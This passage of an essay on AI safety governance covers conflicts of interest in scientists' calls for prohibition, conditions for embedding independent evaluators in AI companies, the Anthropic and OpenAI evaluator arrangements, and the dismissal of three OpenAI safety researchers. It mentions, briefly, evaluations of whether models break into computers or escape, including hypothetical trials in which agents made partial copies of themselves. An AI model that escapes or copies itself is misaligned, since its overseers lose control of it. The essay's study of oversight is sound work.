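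The superintelligence statement creates a more serious conflict. Its condition is that the prohibition should last until scientists broadly agree the work is safe. If a government adopted that condition, someone would have to judge whether scientists agreed, and the bodies that Bengio leads would be obvious candidates. He would then be helping to judge whether to lift a ban he had publicly demanded. He might do it fairly, and his colleagues could correct him, but a company waiting for permission would have good grounds to object. He could avoid the problem by promising to leave that judgement to others. His signature on the containment letter conflicts less with his duties, because neither body would have to decide when the letter's recommendations expire.

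No study seems to have measured whether Bengio's signatures have damaged the safety report. The clearest setback was the United States' decision not to back the 2026 edition after commenting on drafts. Its government was also leaving the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, so it may have objected to international bodies in general rather than to this report or its chair. Other governments kept their nominees on the advisory panel after Bengio signed the call for a prohibition. That is evidence of his standing with officials, who can read a disclaimer and may value his fame, but it is little evidence of his standing with the public.

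Hinton's public statements put less at risk for other people. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and he leads no official assessment, though he advises on the safety report. When he exaggerates, listeners may think less of him, and perhaps of AI researchers generally, but no panel's findings depend on his reputation. He also has no committee to moderate what he says. For someone who feels bound to demand a ban, his position is the easier one to defend, but governments have less reason to treat his statements as the considered view of his field.

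### Evaluators inside the companies

The organisations that test AI systems have a stronger claim to be science arbiters than either man. They answer questions such as whether a model can break into a computer, and a government or a company decides how to respond. But the companies own the models, so evaluators depend on the companies whose models they test.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations addressed this problem in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of September 2026. They want all the leading AI companies to let independent evaluators work inside them, on five conditions:

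- AI companies may not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations and let them say publicly where they disagree.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may remove only sensitive material, such as trade secrets or private data, under a time-limited process.
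- Companies should not punish unflattering findings, whether by lawsuits or by cutting off funding.
- Evaluators should get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories include people who disagree sharply about extinction, such as Hinton, Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group forecasts superhuman AI within a few years. People can want an honest test without agreeing on what it will find, so demanding one is less divisive than calling for prohibition.

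Anthropic met part of it the next month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company said it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

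OpenAI's choice of four organisations fits the condition about differing viewpoints. An agreed scope fits less well with employee-level access, because an evaluator may find that the important question lies outside that scope. The redactions could make a report useless if the companies use them to hide how a model escaped, but not if they hide only details such as a customer's name.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound more independent than it is. Bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR's staff are there because Anthropic invited them. Even if they never soften a report to keep their access, outsiders can't be sure of that, which makes the reports less credible.

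### Whether evaluators' staff should sign demands

The September letter makes a prescriptive demand of companies, not governments, and its signatories include staff of two evaluators, the chief executive of Transluce and a member of METR's policy staff. Two months later both organisations were among OpenAI's assessors. Everyone signed "in their personal capacity", with employers listed only for identification, but that is easier to accept from a junior engineer than from a chief executive. The signatories were also asking for more of the work that some of their employers do, so Calo's suspicion about commercial motives could apply to them too.

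There are good arguments for letting evaluators' staff sign. They may know more than anyone else outside the companies about how current models behave, and confidentiality often prevents them from publishing the details. A general call for stronger containment may be their only way to tell the public what they have concluded. If they keep quiet, company executives and people who have never tested a model will have more influence on the debate. A ban on signing would also make it harder to recruit people who care about the danger, and some of the best testers took up the work because of that concern.

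The case against testers signing such statements rests on situations where the results are open to interpretation. In the hypothetical hospital trials, somebody had to decide whether six partial copies counted as escapes. If that person had signed a call to ban such agents, the developer would say the count was biased, and might be right. The experiments on advocacy mostly found small effects on trust, but their participants had nothing at stake. A company that stood to lose a product launch would look much harder for a reason to reject the finding. Thousands of other researchers can sign a letter, but only a few organisations have the access needed to test the models.

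Both sides have a point, and the content of the demand should decide most cases. Evaluators know better than anyone what access an honest test requires, and demanding that access does not commit them to any result. Demanding a ban on a kind of system is different, because their own findings could help bring the ban about. People who classify results should not sign letters demanding such a ban, at least while they are testing the systems concerned. Colleagues who work on other things could still sign, provided the organisation discloses this in its reports.

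Testers who sign no statements have opinions too, so not signing would not make their results reliable. An organisation could better protect its findings by publishing its definition of an escape before the trials begin and having two people classify each doubtful log without knowing which company built the model. A signatory who works under these rules may deserve more trust than a colleague who signs nothing but decides what counts as an escape after the trials.

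### The dismissals at OpenAI

People who work for AI companies risk dismissal, a more direct consequence than lost credibility. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and that the three had broken policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

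The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was handled, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what the company said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information METR received and what the policies allowed. A company has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets, but it can also use rules meant to protect them to punish an inconvenient employee.

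None of the three lost a job for signing a demand, so the case is not evidence about advocacy. It does show a gap in the September conditions, which would protect evaluators from retaliation but do not mention the employees who talk to them. The right to talk privately with staff does evaluators little good if the staff are afraid to be candid. Whatever the facts of the dispute, other employees may have become more cautious, so the public should be slow to conclude that a company's scientists are content when its name is missing from a list of signatories.
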